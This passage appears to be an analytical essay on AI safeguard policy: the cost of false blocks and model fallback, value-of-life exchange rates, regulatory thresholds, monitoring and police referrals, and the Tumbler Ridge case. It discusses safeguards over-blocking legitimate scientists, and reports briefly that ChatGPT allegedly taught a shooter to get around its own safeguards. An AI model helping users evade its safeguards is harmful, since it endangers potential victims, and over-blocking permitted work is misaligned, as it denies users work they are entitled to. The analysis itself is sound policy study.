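To work out how many users are affected from the share of sessions affected, we need to know how the interventions are distributed among users. Suppose everyone has ten sessions a week and 5% of all sessions fall back. If fallbacks occur at random, 40% of users have at least one each week, so the number needed to harm (NNH) is 2.5 users. If they all happen to the same 5% of users, the NNH is 20 users, but those users lose Fable in every session. The second case has the better NNH and may well be the worse outcome,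 because a person can tolerate one weaker answer a fortnight but can't use Fable for a job if every session falls back.

### Whether fallback to a strong model costs anything

These NNHs might hardly matter when the side effect is an answer from Opus, which is itself one of the best models available. We can estimate how much users lose by comparing the two models on the kinds of work that the safeguards divert.

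The objection is fairly convincing for biology and chemistry today. When safeguards divert a biologist from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, the biologist loses roughly the gap between Opus 5's scores and those of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.

| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in lab protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | 9.1 |
| Analysing gene activity across tissue | 77.6% | 72.5% | 5.1 |
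| Designing protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | 3.5 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 49.3% | 47.7% | 1.6 |
| Analysing single cells | 61.9% | 60.6% | 1.3 |
| Ranking protein designs | 49.3% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
| Data puzzles that human experts solved | 90.3% | 91.4% | −1.1 |
| Extending lab protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Data puzzles that no human expert solved | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

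The average gap is only 1.4 points, and Opus 5 is ahead on three of the ten tasks. Clinicians also seem to lose little. On 525 physician-written conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 74.2% and Opus 5 scored 73.4%. However, Fable 5.1 ran with its safeguards on, so Opus 5 may have written some of its answers.

The loss was probably larger at launch, when biology requests went to Opus 4.8. In blind comparisons at the time, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Inventing a hypothesis is more open-ended than most tasks in the table, and benchmarks with fixed answers may miss what a better model adds to such work. Fable 5.1 also had a much larger lead on the long scientific tasks described earlier. Those tasks span many sciences, but the lead suggests that the table understates the loss on long projects.

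The objection is weaker in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 55.8% and Opus 5 52.3%. If the safeguards explain the whole difference between Mythos and Fable, they removed more than half of Mythos's lead over Opus 5. The 95% confidence interval for that 5.1-point difference runs from about zero to 10 points.

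Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* found a larger loss after Anthropic added the classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return from its suspension. The model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable lost about half of its lead. Fable's results on professional-services tasks barely changed. If Opus 4.8 had performed at its usual level on the programming tasks diverted to it, about half of the benchmark's tasks would have had to be diverted to produce such a drop. Either the classifier intervened very often, the diverted tasks were ones on which Fable had an unusually large lead, or switching models partway through a task hurt performance.

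The measured loss also depends on how a tester counts interventions. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero for every task on which its safeguards intervened. That scoring is right for a developer who hasn't set up fallback to Opus, because they get no answer from Opus when a safeguard intervenes. The same false positive can therefore lower quality by a point or two for a customer with fallback and fail the entire task for a customer without it.

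Fallback can also reduce safety slightly. In Anthropic's automated audit, Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse on several measures with fallback switched on, because some conversations passed to older models that follow the company's intended behaviour less reliably. In a separate test of prompt injection, 23% of runs fell back, but attacks succeeded about as rarely in those runs (0.06%) as in the others (0.07%).

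If Opus 5 can do nearly everything in biology that Mythos 5.1 can, then falling back to Opus 5 takes little away from attackers as well as from legitimate users. Anthropic can reasonably answer that average scores don't matter much here, because a weapons project would benefit most from the particular skills where the gap is widest, such as fixing a laboratory protocol that keeps failing. But in that case, fallback also most hurts the legitimate scientists who spend their days fixing protocols, even if the average loss is low.

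## How to value a prevented harm against a blocked request

Two people can agree on how many legitimate requests a safeguard blocks for each harm it prevents and still disagree about whether to keep it. They may differ on the exchange rate, which is how many blocked requests one prevented harm is worth. Supporters of a wide safety margin usually assume a much higher rate than their critics. A company can change the number of blocks by checking whether attackers can go elsewhere or by building a better classifier, but it still needs a rate to decide how many are acceptable.

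### The exchange rate

A safeguard is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the false blocks it causes. The limit is therefore

maximum false blocks per harm prevented = value of the harm / cost of a block.

This is the treatment threshold in another form, since both depend only on how bad the harm is compared with a block.

| Harm prevented | Block costs $0.10 | Block costs $1 | Block costs $10 |
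|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cyber incident | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| One death ($14.2 million) | 142 million | 14.2 million | 1.42 million |
| $1 billion disaster | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |

If a $20 monthly plan covers 200 requests, a subscriber pays ten cents per request. At a wage of $30 an hour, $1 is two minutes of work and $10 is twenty minutes.

The figure for one death, $14.2 million, is the official US value of a statistical life for 2025, from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Such values reflect what people give up for small reductions in risk. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices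 and incomes. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used about £1.65 million in 2008, roughly a third of the 2012 US figure. That value comes from *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn.

The classifier in the earlier worked example blocked about 10.5 million legitimate sessions for each harm it prevented. If that harm were a $1 million incident, the classifier would narrowly fail the test even if each block cost only 10 cents. If the harm were a death, it would pass if each block cost less than about $1.35. For a $1 billion disaster, it would pass at any cost in the table.

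The value of a prevented harm and the cost of a block are both averages, and rare cases can dominate them. If one block in 10 million delayed medical research enough to cause a death, the average cost of a block would rise by $1.42. A block that otherwise cost $1 would then cost $2.42, and the maximum number of blocks justified to prevent one death would fall from 14.2 million to about 5.9 million. The same can happen to the value of the harm when losses are heavy-tailed.

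### Limits that governments already use

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same figures.

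Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person, not far above the value of a statistical life, although both laws count a serious injury the same as a death. But the number of people seems to come more from negotiation than from calculation. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and New York's original law set it at 100 or more, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Halving the number doubled the implied value per person. The origins of medical thresholds can be just as unclear. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that many guidelines call a five-year risk of another blood clot high if it is above 30% and low if it is 3% or less, but that it is unclear how these figures were calculated.

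The two laws also don't specify how likely a disaster has to be before the risk counts as material, so a company can't use them to calculate a maximum number of false blocks.

Anterola and colleagues also use $1 billion, but as a reference level for the total harm expected per year from all incidents. A million frauds of $1,000 each would reach that level, though each would be far below the size in the legal definition. A $100 billion disaster would far exceed that size, but a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of one would add only $100 million a year to expected harm. On their central assumptions, the extra harm from a public model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would stay below $1 billion a year only if safeguards cut it to about 1.5% of what open access would cause.

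*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, sets limits on an individual's yearly probability of death and a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

| Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | One incident, with no stated probability (SB 53 and RAISE Act) |
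| $1 billion a year | Expected extra harm from all cyberattacks (Anterola and colleagues) |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | A worker's risk of death (HSE) |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Risk of death imposed on a member of the public (HSE) |
| 1 in a million a year | Risk of death that is broadly acceptable (HSE) |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more (HSE) |

Anthropic's highest estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from new biological weapons is 1 in 50 per decade, or about 1 in 500 a year. That is ten times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and the catastrophe would be far worse. The comparison is rough. HSE based its limit on the risk that British ministers judged barely tolerable for people living near the industrial plants on Canvey Island, and warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers. Anthropic's estimate also covers a whole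 class of weapons rather than one site.

The annual probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators also count each death more heavily in a larger accident. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths but 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare.

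British law also gives extra weight to safety. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can reject a practicable precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE has no fixed formula for this, but its rules of thumb let costs exceed benefits by a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. At $1 per block, these factors would raise the maximum number of blocks justified to prevent one death from 14.2 million to between 28 million and 142 million. The argument for this extra weight is weaker for AI safeguards, because an employer creates the danger and pays for the precaution, whereas an AI company leaves much of the burden of false blocks to its users, some of whom are trying to save lives themselves.

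### From acceptable risk to capability thresholds

A company that has decided how much harm is acceptable still has to turn that decision into something it can test before releasing a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which specify the model capabilities at which a company must add safeguards.

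Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these concern the harm itself. They also let a company express the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, which helps it avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. But risk estimates are unreliable, whereas companies can test capabilities fairly well. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

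Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most $1 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks, and researchers estimate that each percentage point of success on a simulated attack adds $100 million. The capability threshold is then a success rate of 10%, and a company whose model does better has to add safeguards or restrict access. But if each point really adds $1 billion, the threshold should have been 1%. If each point adds $10 million, a model that succeeded every time would only just reach the limit. With errors this large, it makes sense that Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Expert judgement and the benefits of a capability should count too.

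The same argument can justify looser safeguards. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. That can make a threshold too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the capability can't access the model.

Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms and defining clearly which dangers each limit covers. US rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company that applied one limit separately to 20 kinds of misuse would allow 20 times as much total risk as a company that applied it once to all 20 together.

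### When the blocked user protects someone else

A classifier that blocks some requests by mistake is more like a quarantine than a drug. Patients can refuse a drug if its side effects seem to outweigh its benefits, but nobody asks users to consent to a mistaken block, which mostly protects strangers. Quarantine similarly confines some healthy people to protect others.

This matters little if everyone shares the burden. Suppose a safeguard prevents one death among a million users and causes a million false blocks that cost $1 each. If every user has one block, each pays $1 for a reduction in risk worth $14.20, and most would probably agree to that. Now suppose all the blocks fall on 1,000 biologists. Each loses $1,000 and still gains only $14.20 worth of safety. Hardly any would agree, although the total cost and benefit are unchanged.

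A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on well-being, would keep the safeguard in both cases. Concentrating the blocks would matter to a utilitarian only if it increased the total harm, perhaps because a biologist can tolerate one block but gives up a project after a thousand. The usual objection is that a policy with a good total effect can still place an intolerable burden on a few people. HSE raises the same objection about risk, pointing out that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the danger any one person may face.

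A rights-based view sets limits that no total benefit can override. It tends to favour potential victims, who never agreed to the risk. In 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a football match. He argued that the station should rescue the technician at once, however many viewers would miss part of the match. By analogy, no number of trivial blocks could outweigh a death, so the exchange rate between them would have no maximum.

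That is hard to accept when the danger is a small probability spread over many people. HSE lists personal convenience among the benefits for which people generally tolerate risk. It also estimates that electricity gives each person in Britain a roughly one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, although electricity saves many lives too. A right to protection seems more plausible as a cap on risk, such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year. Blocked users may also have rights, but declining to answer a question usually seems a lesser wrong than exposing someone to serious danger. Their claim is stronger if a company blocks them because of their nationality.

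Someone concerned with fairness would say that the 1,000 biologists have a legitimate complaint, even if nobody has violated their rights, because they are worse off so that everyone else can be safer. The safeguard produces enough benefit to compensate them 14 times over, but that benefit goes to the public, while the company would have to pay the compensation. The company could more easily offer the biologists faster verification or a cheaper subscription.

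Fairness can also justify stricter safeguards, since people who never use AI bear some of the risk and may get little in return. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who earn a living from the dangerous activity. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals.

HSE combines these approaches. It rules out the highest risks almost regardless of benefit, and weighs costs against benefits below that level. An AI company could cap both the risk to strangers and the share of any profession's requests that it diverts, and use an exchange rate within those caps. But the caps might conflict. If most dangerous requests looked like ordinary virology, the company could not protect strangers without diverting most virologists' requests, and it would have to decide which cap takes priority.

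### Regret

Doctors don't always follow the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is justified, even when researchers calculate it for them. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, asked 41 physicians whether they would treat patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. The physicians read the threshold before the first case of each disease. In the three cases about clots, the probability of disease was 50%, but the ratio of benefit to harm was 10, 3 or 1, which gives thresholds of about 9%, 25% and 50%.

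More physicians chose treatment when the threshold was lower, as the theory predicts. The researchers also asked them how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed it (omission) and treating one who didn't (commission). The answers give another threshold:

regret threshold = 1 / (1 + regret of omission / regret of commission).

This predicted the physicians' choices slightly better than expected utility did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056). A model that combined intuition, including regret, with calculation did significantly better than either. The study was small, the patients were hypothetical, and 25 of the 41 physicians had never treated this kind of leukaemia.

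People who set AI safeguards may be prone to similar regret. Suppose an attack would do $1 million of damage and a false block costs $1. By expected value, a company should accept at most a million false blocks per attack prevented. An executive who would regret a missed attack 20 million times as much as a false block would accept 20 million. Such regret is understandable because an attack can have identifiable victims and make headlines, while nobody may ever trace a late cure to a blocked request. A product manager who reads complaints about false blocks every day and has never seen a serious attack may have the opposite bias.

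Departing from expected value can be reasonable. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. The past risk of death from such activities was low, but a public consultation supported licensing the companies that offer them, and the rules took effect in 1996. HSE cites this as a case where public concern can outweigh the risk figures. If voters want to pay more to prevent some kinds of death, a government can reasonably take that into account. An executive's fear of embarrassment is a much weaker reason to depart from expected value, since the extra blocks hurt users.

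### Who should set the rate

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that wants more customers has an incentive to accept too much risk to strangers. But it may also block too much, since one scandal could lead to lawsuits or cause the government to shut it down, while frustrated biologists account for little of its revenue. So it is hard to predict which way a company's rate will be wrong. The rate may be too strict for biology and too lax for fraud.

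Governments have mixed incentives as well. Voters are more likely to blame officials for a disaster than for research that never happened, which gives officials a reason to be strict. A government that wants its AI industry to stay ahead of a rival country's has a reason to be lenient. Regulators may have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, but companies know more about their models and how people use them.

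Users know best what they lose when a request is blocked. They also have a reason to exaggerate that loss, because each user gains from looser safeguards while strangers bear most of the risk. The same people might choose differently if they had to set a rule without knowing whether they would be a blocked researcher or the victim of an attack.

Companies mostly decide for themselves how many blocked requests a prevented harm is worth, usually without saying so. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard a model must meet before release. Anterola and colleagues add that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum.

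This may change. The RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and other measures. Two months later, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Moses expects the federal government to oppose any binding requirement.

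Different groups could supply the inputs. A regulator could set the value of each kind of harm after consulting the public, as HSE does for industrial risks. Researchers could estimate the cost of a block by asking users what they would pay to avoid one, or by measuring the time they lose. The company would estimate how many blocks its safeguard causes for each harm it prevents, and outside auditors would check the estimate. If the regulator valued a death at $14.2 million and a typical block cost $1, a company that blocked 50 million legitimate requests for each death it prevented would have to loosen the safeguard or explain why one of those figures was wrong.

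## When monitoring should lead to action against a user

A blocked request usually costs a legitimate user a few minutes or a somewhat worse answer. Monitoring can cost an innocent person far more, because it can end in a ban or a visit from the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out what the company does when a ChatGPT user may be planning violence:

- Automated systems scan conversations and flag suspicious ones.
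- Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context.
- OpenAI bans users who have seriously broken its rules, though they can appeal.
- Investigators look more closely at the few cases that suggest serious harm in the real world.
- OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Each action against a user needs its own treatment threshold, because actions differ in how much benefit they bring if the user is dangerous and how much harm they do if the user is not.

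### How many innocent people each step affects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them will attack someone this year unless stopped. The automated system flags 90% of these attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then ban 80% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the flagged innocent people. Investigators report 75% of the banned attackers and 5% of the banned innocent people to the police.

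| Step | Attackers affected | Innocent people affected | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | 100 | 100 million | 1 million |
| Flag and human review | 90 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Ban | 72 | 2,000 | 28 |
| Report to the police | 54 | 100 | 2 |

"Innocent" here means only that the person would not have attacked anyone. Some of the 2,000 may have broken the company's rules in other ways.

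The automated system is right about 99.9% of innocent users, yet more than 99.9% of the people it flags are innocent. This is the base-rate problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic account of it in computer security, applied to software that watches a network for break-ins. In its main example, which *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) reproduces for students, a network generates a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from intruders. If the software catches every intrusion but wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

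Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection software is limited mainly by how well it avoids false alarms, rather than how well it spots intruders. He also expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm. The problem is worse in the chatbot example because attackers there are 20 times rarer than intruders' records in Axelsson's example.

### A threshold for each step

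Suppose an attack does $100 million of harm, roughly the value of seven lives at the official US figure for one life. Reporting the user to the police has a 20% chance of preventing the attack, while a ban alone has a 0.1% chance, because an attacker can open another account or manage without a chatbot. A wrongful report costs an innocent person $100,000 on average, and a wrongful ban costs $200.

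Like a medical test, human review of a conversation prevents harm only if it leads to a further step. Suppose the review itself costs $10 in lost privacy and reviewers' time. Suppose also that a flagged innocent person has a 2% chance of a ban, which adds $4 to the expected cost, and a 0.1% chance of a police report, which adds $100.

| Step | Benefit if the user is an attacker | Harm if the user is innocent | Most innocent people worth affecting per attacker |
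|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | About $12 million | $114 | About 106,000 |
| Ban | $100,000 | $200 | 500 |
| Report to the police | $20 million | $100,000 | 200 |

On these numbers, the company should ban a user who has a 1 in 300 chance of being an attacker but should not call the police. Banning someone without reporting them can therefore be consistent, although it may look like a half-measure afterwards. The table leaves out one drawback of a ban, which is that the company can no longer see whether the user's conversations are becoming more dangerous.

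Most of the expected cost of the earlier steps comes from the chance that they lead to a police report, the most harmful step. A mistaken flag has an expected cost of $114, of which $100 comes from the small chance that it ends in a police report. A company that wants to scan more widely should therefore first make sure that its investigators rarely report the wrong person.

The company in the example affects far fewer innocent people per attacker than the limits allow, but reporting many more users could still do more harm than good. Suppose it reported everyone it banned. The police would hear about 18 more attackers and 1,900 more innocent people, or about 106 innocent people for each extra attacker, which is still below the limit of 200. But the police would also get 2,072 reports instead of 154, and might investigate each one less thoroughly. If the chance that reporting an attacker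 prevents an attack fell from 20% to 15%, reporting 72 attackers would prevent no more attacks than reporting 54 did, and the extra reports would only do harm.

Milder steps can help with users who fall between two thresholds. In October 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. A novelist whose chat ends by mistake loses little, so OpenAI can end a chat on much weaker evidence than it needs for a ban.

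### What OpenAI's referral figures show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say how many users or conversations these came from, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as it did a year earlier, that would be about 100 referrals a year per 100 million users. This is close to the 154 in the example, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the real referrals concerned people who would have hurt someone.

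Sometimes it is unclear even after an arrest whether the user was dangerous. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversations. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts who spoke to BBC News Brasil also stressed the need to examine the full context. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of a man who didn't mean what he wrote.

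OpenAI reports suspected child abuse at roughly 300 times the rate at which it refers users for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. The two rates may still be consistent, because an abusive image can itself be evidence of a crime, and software can recognise copies of known images very reliably. A violent conversation is only weak evidence of what its author will do later.

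### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

Signs of a mental health crisis are much more common than plans to attack someone. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

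OpenAI warned that these estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. It gave the same reason as Axelsson. It compared the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The company also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in both kinds of conversation. OpenAI gave only this relative reduction, without absolute rates for real traffic. The update improved about one reply in 15 if 10% had fallen short before, or about one in 154 if 1% had. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%, for an NNT of about 7. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models often handled them badly, and a better reply doesn't always reduce harm to the person.

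Suicidal plans call for a different response from planned attacks because they are more common and because help can be gentle. Suppose a detector catches 80% of users with suicidal plans and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would flag about eight people by mistake for each person at risk it caught. A kind reply and a crisis line number would do very little harm to those eight people. Sending police officers to their homes would frighten them and might make some of them avoid asking for help in future.

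According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while it sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who can call the police. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, OpenAI can take the intermediate step of alerting the parent. But these alerts can fail. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. Missed alerts are especially harmful if parents take silence to mean that their child is fine.

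### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Canadian police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

The account had gone through the first few steps described above. CGTN (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that conversations describing violent scenarios triggered OpenAI's monitoring system, and that employees debated whether to alert the authorities. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which the company's standard for a referral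 then required (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI had changed that standard by the time of the letter. It had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier to refine it. OpenAI no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it sees a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary said the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

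The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. An American journalist later revealed some of her conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If so, ChatGPT's safeguards failed as well as the referral standard.

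Outsiders still can't judge how clear the warning signs were. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general says the company refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

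### What a lower standard would have cost

A lower standard would have applied to every account that looked like this one, and the reviewers had no way of knowing which of those users would become a killer. The eight deaths alone therefore don't show that the old standard was wrong. That depends on how many similar accounts there were, which OpenAI hasn't said.

The next table assumes that one of these accounts belonged to a future attacker, and that a report would have had a 20% chance of preventing the attack. It puts the harm from the attack at $114 million, counting only the eight deaths. The last column gives the average cost per wrongful report at which the lower standard's harm would equal its benefit.

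| Similar accounts | Innocent people reported per attack prevented | Break-even cost of a wrongful report |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 2,500 | About $45,500 |
| 5,000 | About 25,000 | About $4,500 |
| 50,000 | About 250,000 | About $450 |

Most wrongful reports might lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation with a police officer. But if one in 100 led to a detention that cost the person $100,000, detentions alone would add $1,000 to the average cost of a wrongful report. The lower standard would then clearly be right with 500 similar accounts and wrong with 50,000. With 5,000, it would depend on what happened to the 99 in 100 people who weren't detained.

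The 20% may be too high for this case. A report in June 2025 would have reached the police about eight months before the shooting, and they might have found nothing they could act on. But the table leaves out the injured survivors and the effect on the town, and a report could also prevent other violence.

The shooting is still evidence about the old standard. If OpenAI had banned 5,000 similar users and each had a one in a million chance of carrying out an attack, there would have been only a 0.5% chance of at least one attack among them. Anyone who thought the risk was that low should now think it was higher. Someone who already thought it was one in 5,000 has much less reason to change their mind, because they would have expected one attack at that rate.

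Judging the rule only by the attacks it misses would steadily lower the standard for reporting users, because a company's failure to report a future killer can become international news. When a company reports someone who never attacks anyone, the police close the case, and nobody knows whether the report was a mistake or prevented an attack. OpenAI could get better evidence by sampling the accounts it banned for violence but did not report, and working with police or independent researchers to find out how many of their owners later hurt someone. The study would intrude on the privacy of people who had mostly done nothing wrong, so it would need strict limits on who could see the names.

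### The privacy cost to everyone else

Monitoring also takes some privacy from every user. In the example with 100 million users, police reports prevent about 11 attacks a year, a benefit of roughly $1.1 billion. Reviews, bans and reports do about $11 million of harm to innocent people. The whole system is worthwhile if the average user would pay less than about $11 a year to avoid the scanning.

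That conclusion depends heavily on the number of attackers. With one attacker among the 100 million users instead of 100, the expected benefit would fall to about $10.9 million. The harm to innocent people would still be about $11.4 million, so the system would do more harm than good even if nobody minded the scanning.

Storing conversations adds to the loss of privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all traffic on these models, and on future models of similar or greater ability, to be stored for 30 days. The rule also covers customers who use the models through another company's platform. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, would not train new models on it, would log every time an employee looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

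The change mainly affected businesses, because Anthropic already kept ordinary subscribers' conversations for a period. Some businesses had negotiated agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the new rule overrode these agreements and customers could not opt out at launch. For a law firm or a hospital, that could be a good reason not to use the model.

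Anthropic had two main reasons for the rule. Some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look harmless, so a system that discards each request immediately will miss them. Stored conversations also help the company find and fix false positives, so some of the privacy that customers give up helps keep others from being wrongly blocked.

Deleting conversations after 30 days instead of a year reduces the amount of text that a hacker could steal at any one time by about 92%. It also leaves less for governments to demand. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, along with 28 emergency requests. But someone who spreads a weapons project over several months may leave too little evidence in any 30-day period for the company to recognise it.

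Letting businesses opt out of monitoring would help those with the most sensitive data, but attackers would want to opt out too. An AI company could limit the option to customers whose identity it has verified and who agree to do some monitoring of their own. The customer's conversations would then stay private from the AI company, but someone would still check what its employees type.

Monitoring can also discourage people from talking about their problems. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week stopped confiding in ChatGPT because they feared a report, 12,000 people would lose whatever help it gives them. Some might turn to a friend or a doctor, and others might tell nobody. A company can reduce this fear by stating plainly which conversations could lead to a police report. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact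 whom it could notify if they seemed to need support.

Companies also monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour, and false alarms can outnumber real ones there too. But pausing an agent by mistake does far less harm than reporting an innocent person to the police, so a company can act on much weaker evidence.

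## How companies should report what their safeguards do

An outsider can check how many legitimate requests a company blocks for each harm it prevents only with absolute figures for both. Companies more often publish relative changes, such as 85% fewer fallbacks, which are hard to interpret on their own. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with drug trials, and their experiments show how much the choice between relative and absolute figures affects people's decisions.

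### Why medical trials report both figures

In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk* (1993), Malenka, Baron and colleagues asked 470 patients to imagine having a serious disease and to choose between two equally effective drugs. The researchers described one drug's benefit as a relative reduction and the other's as an absolute reduction. Of the patients, 56.8% chose the drug described by its relative reduction, 14.7% chose the other, and the rest had no preference or couldn't decide.

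Forrow, Taylor and Arnold found a similar effect among doctors in *Absolutely relative* (1992). They presented the same trial results to 235 doctors in both relative and absolute terms, and 108 gave different answers about whether they would treat. Ninety-seven of those 108 were more inclined to treat after reading the relative figure.

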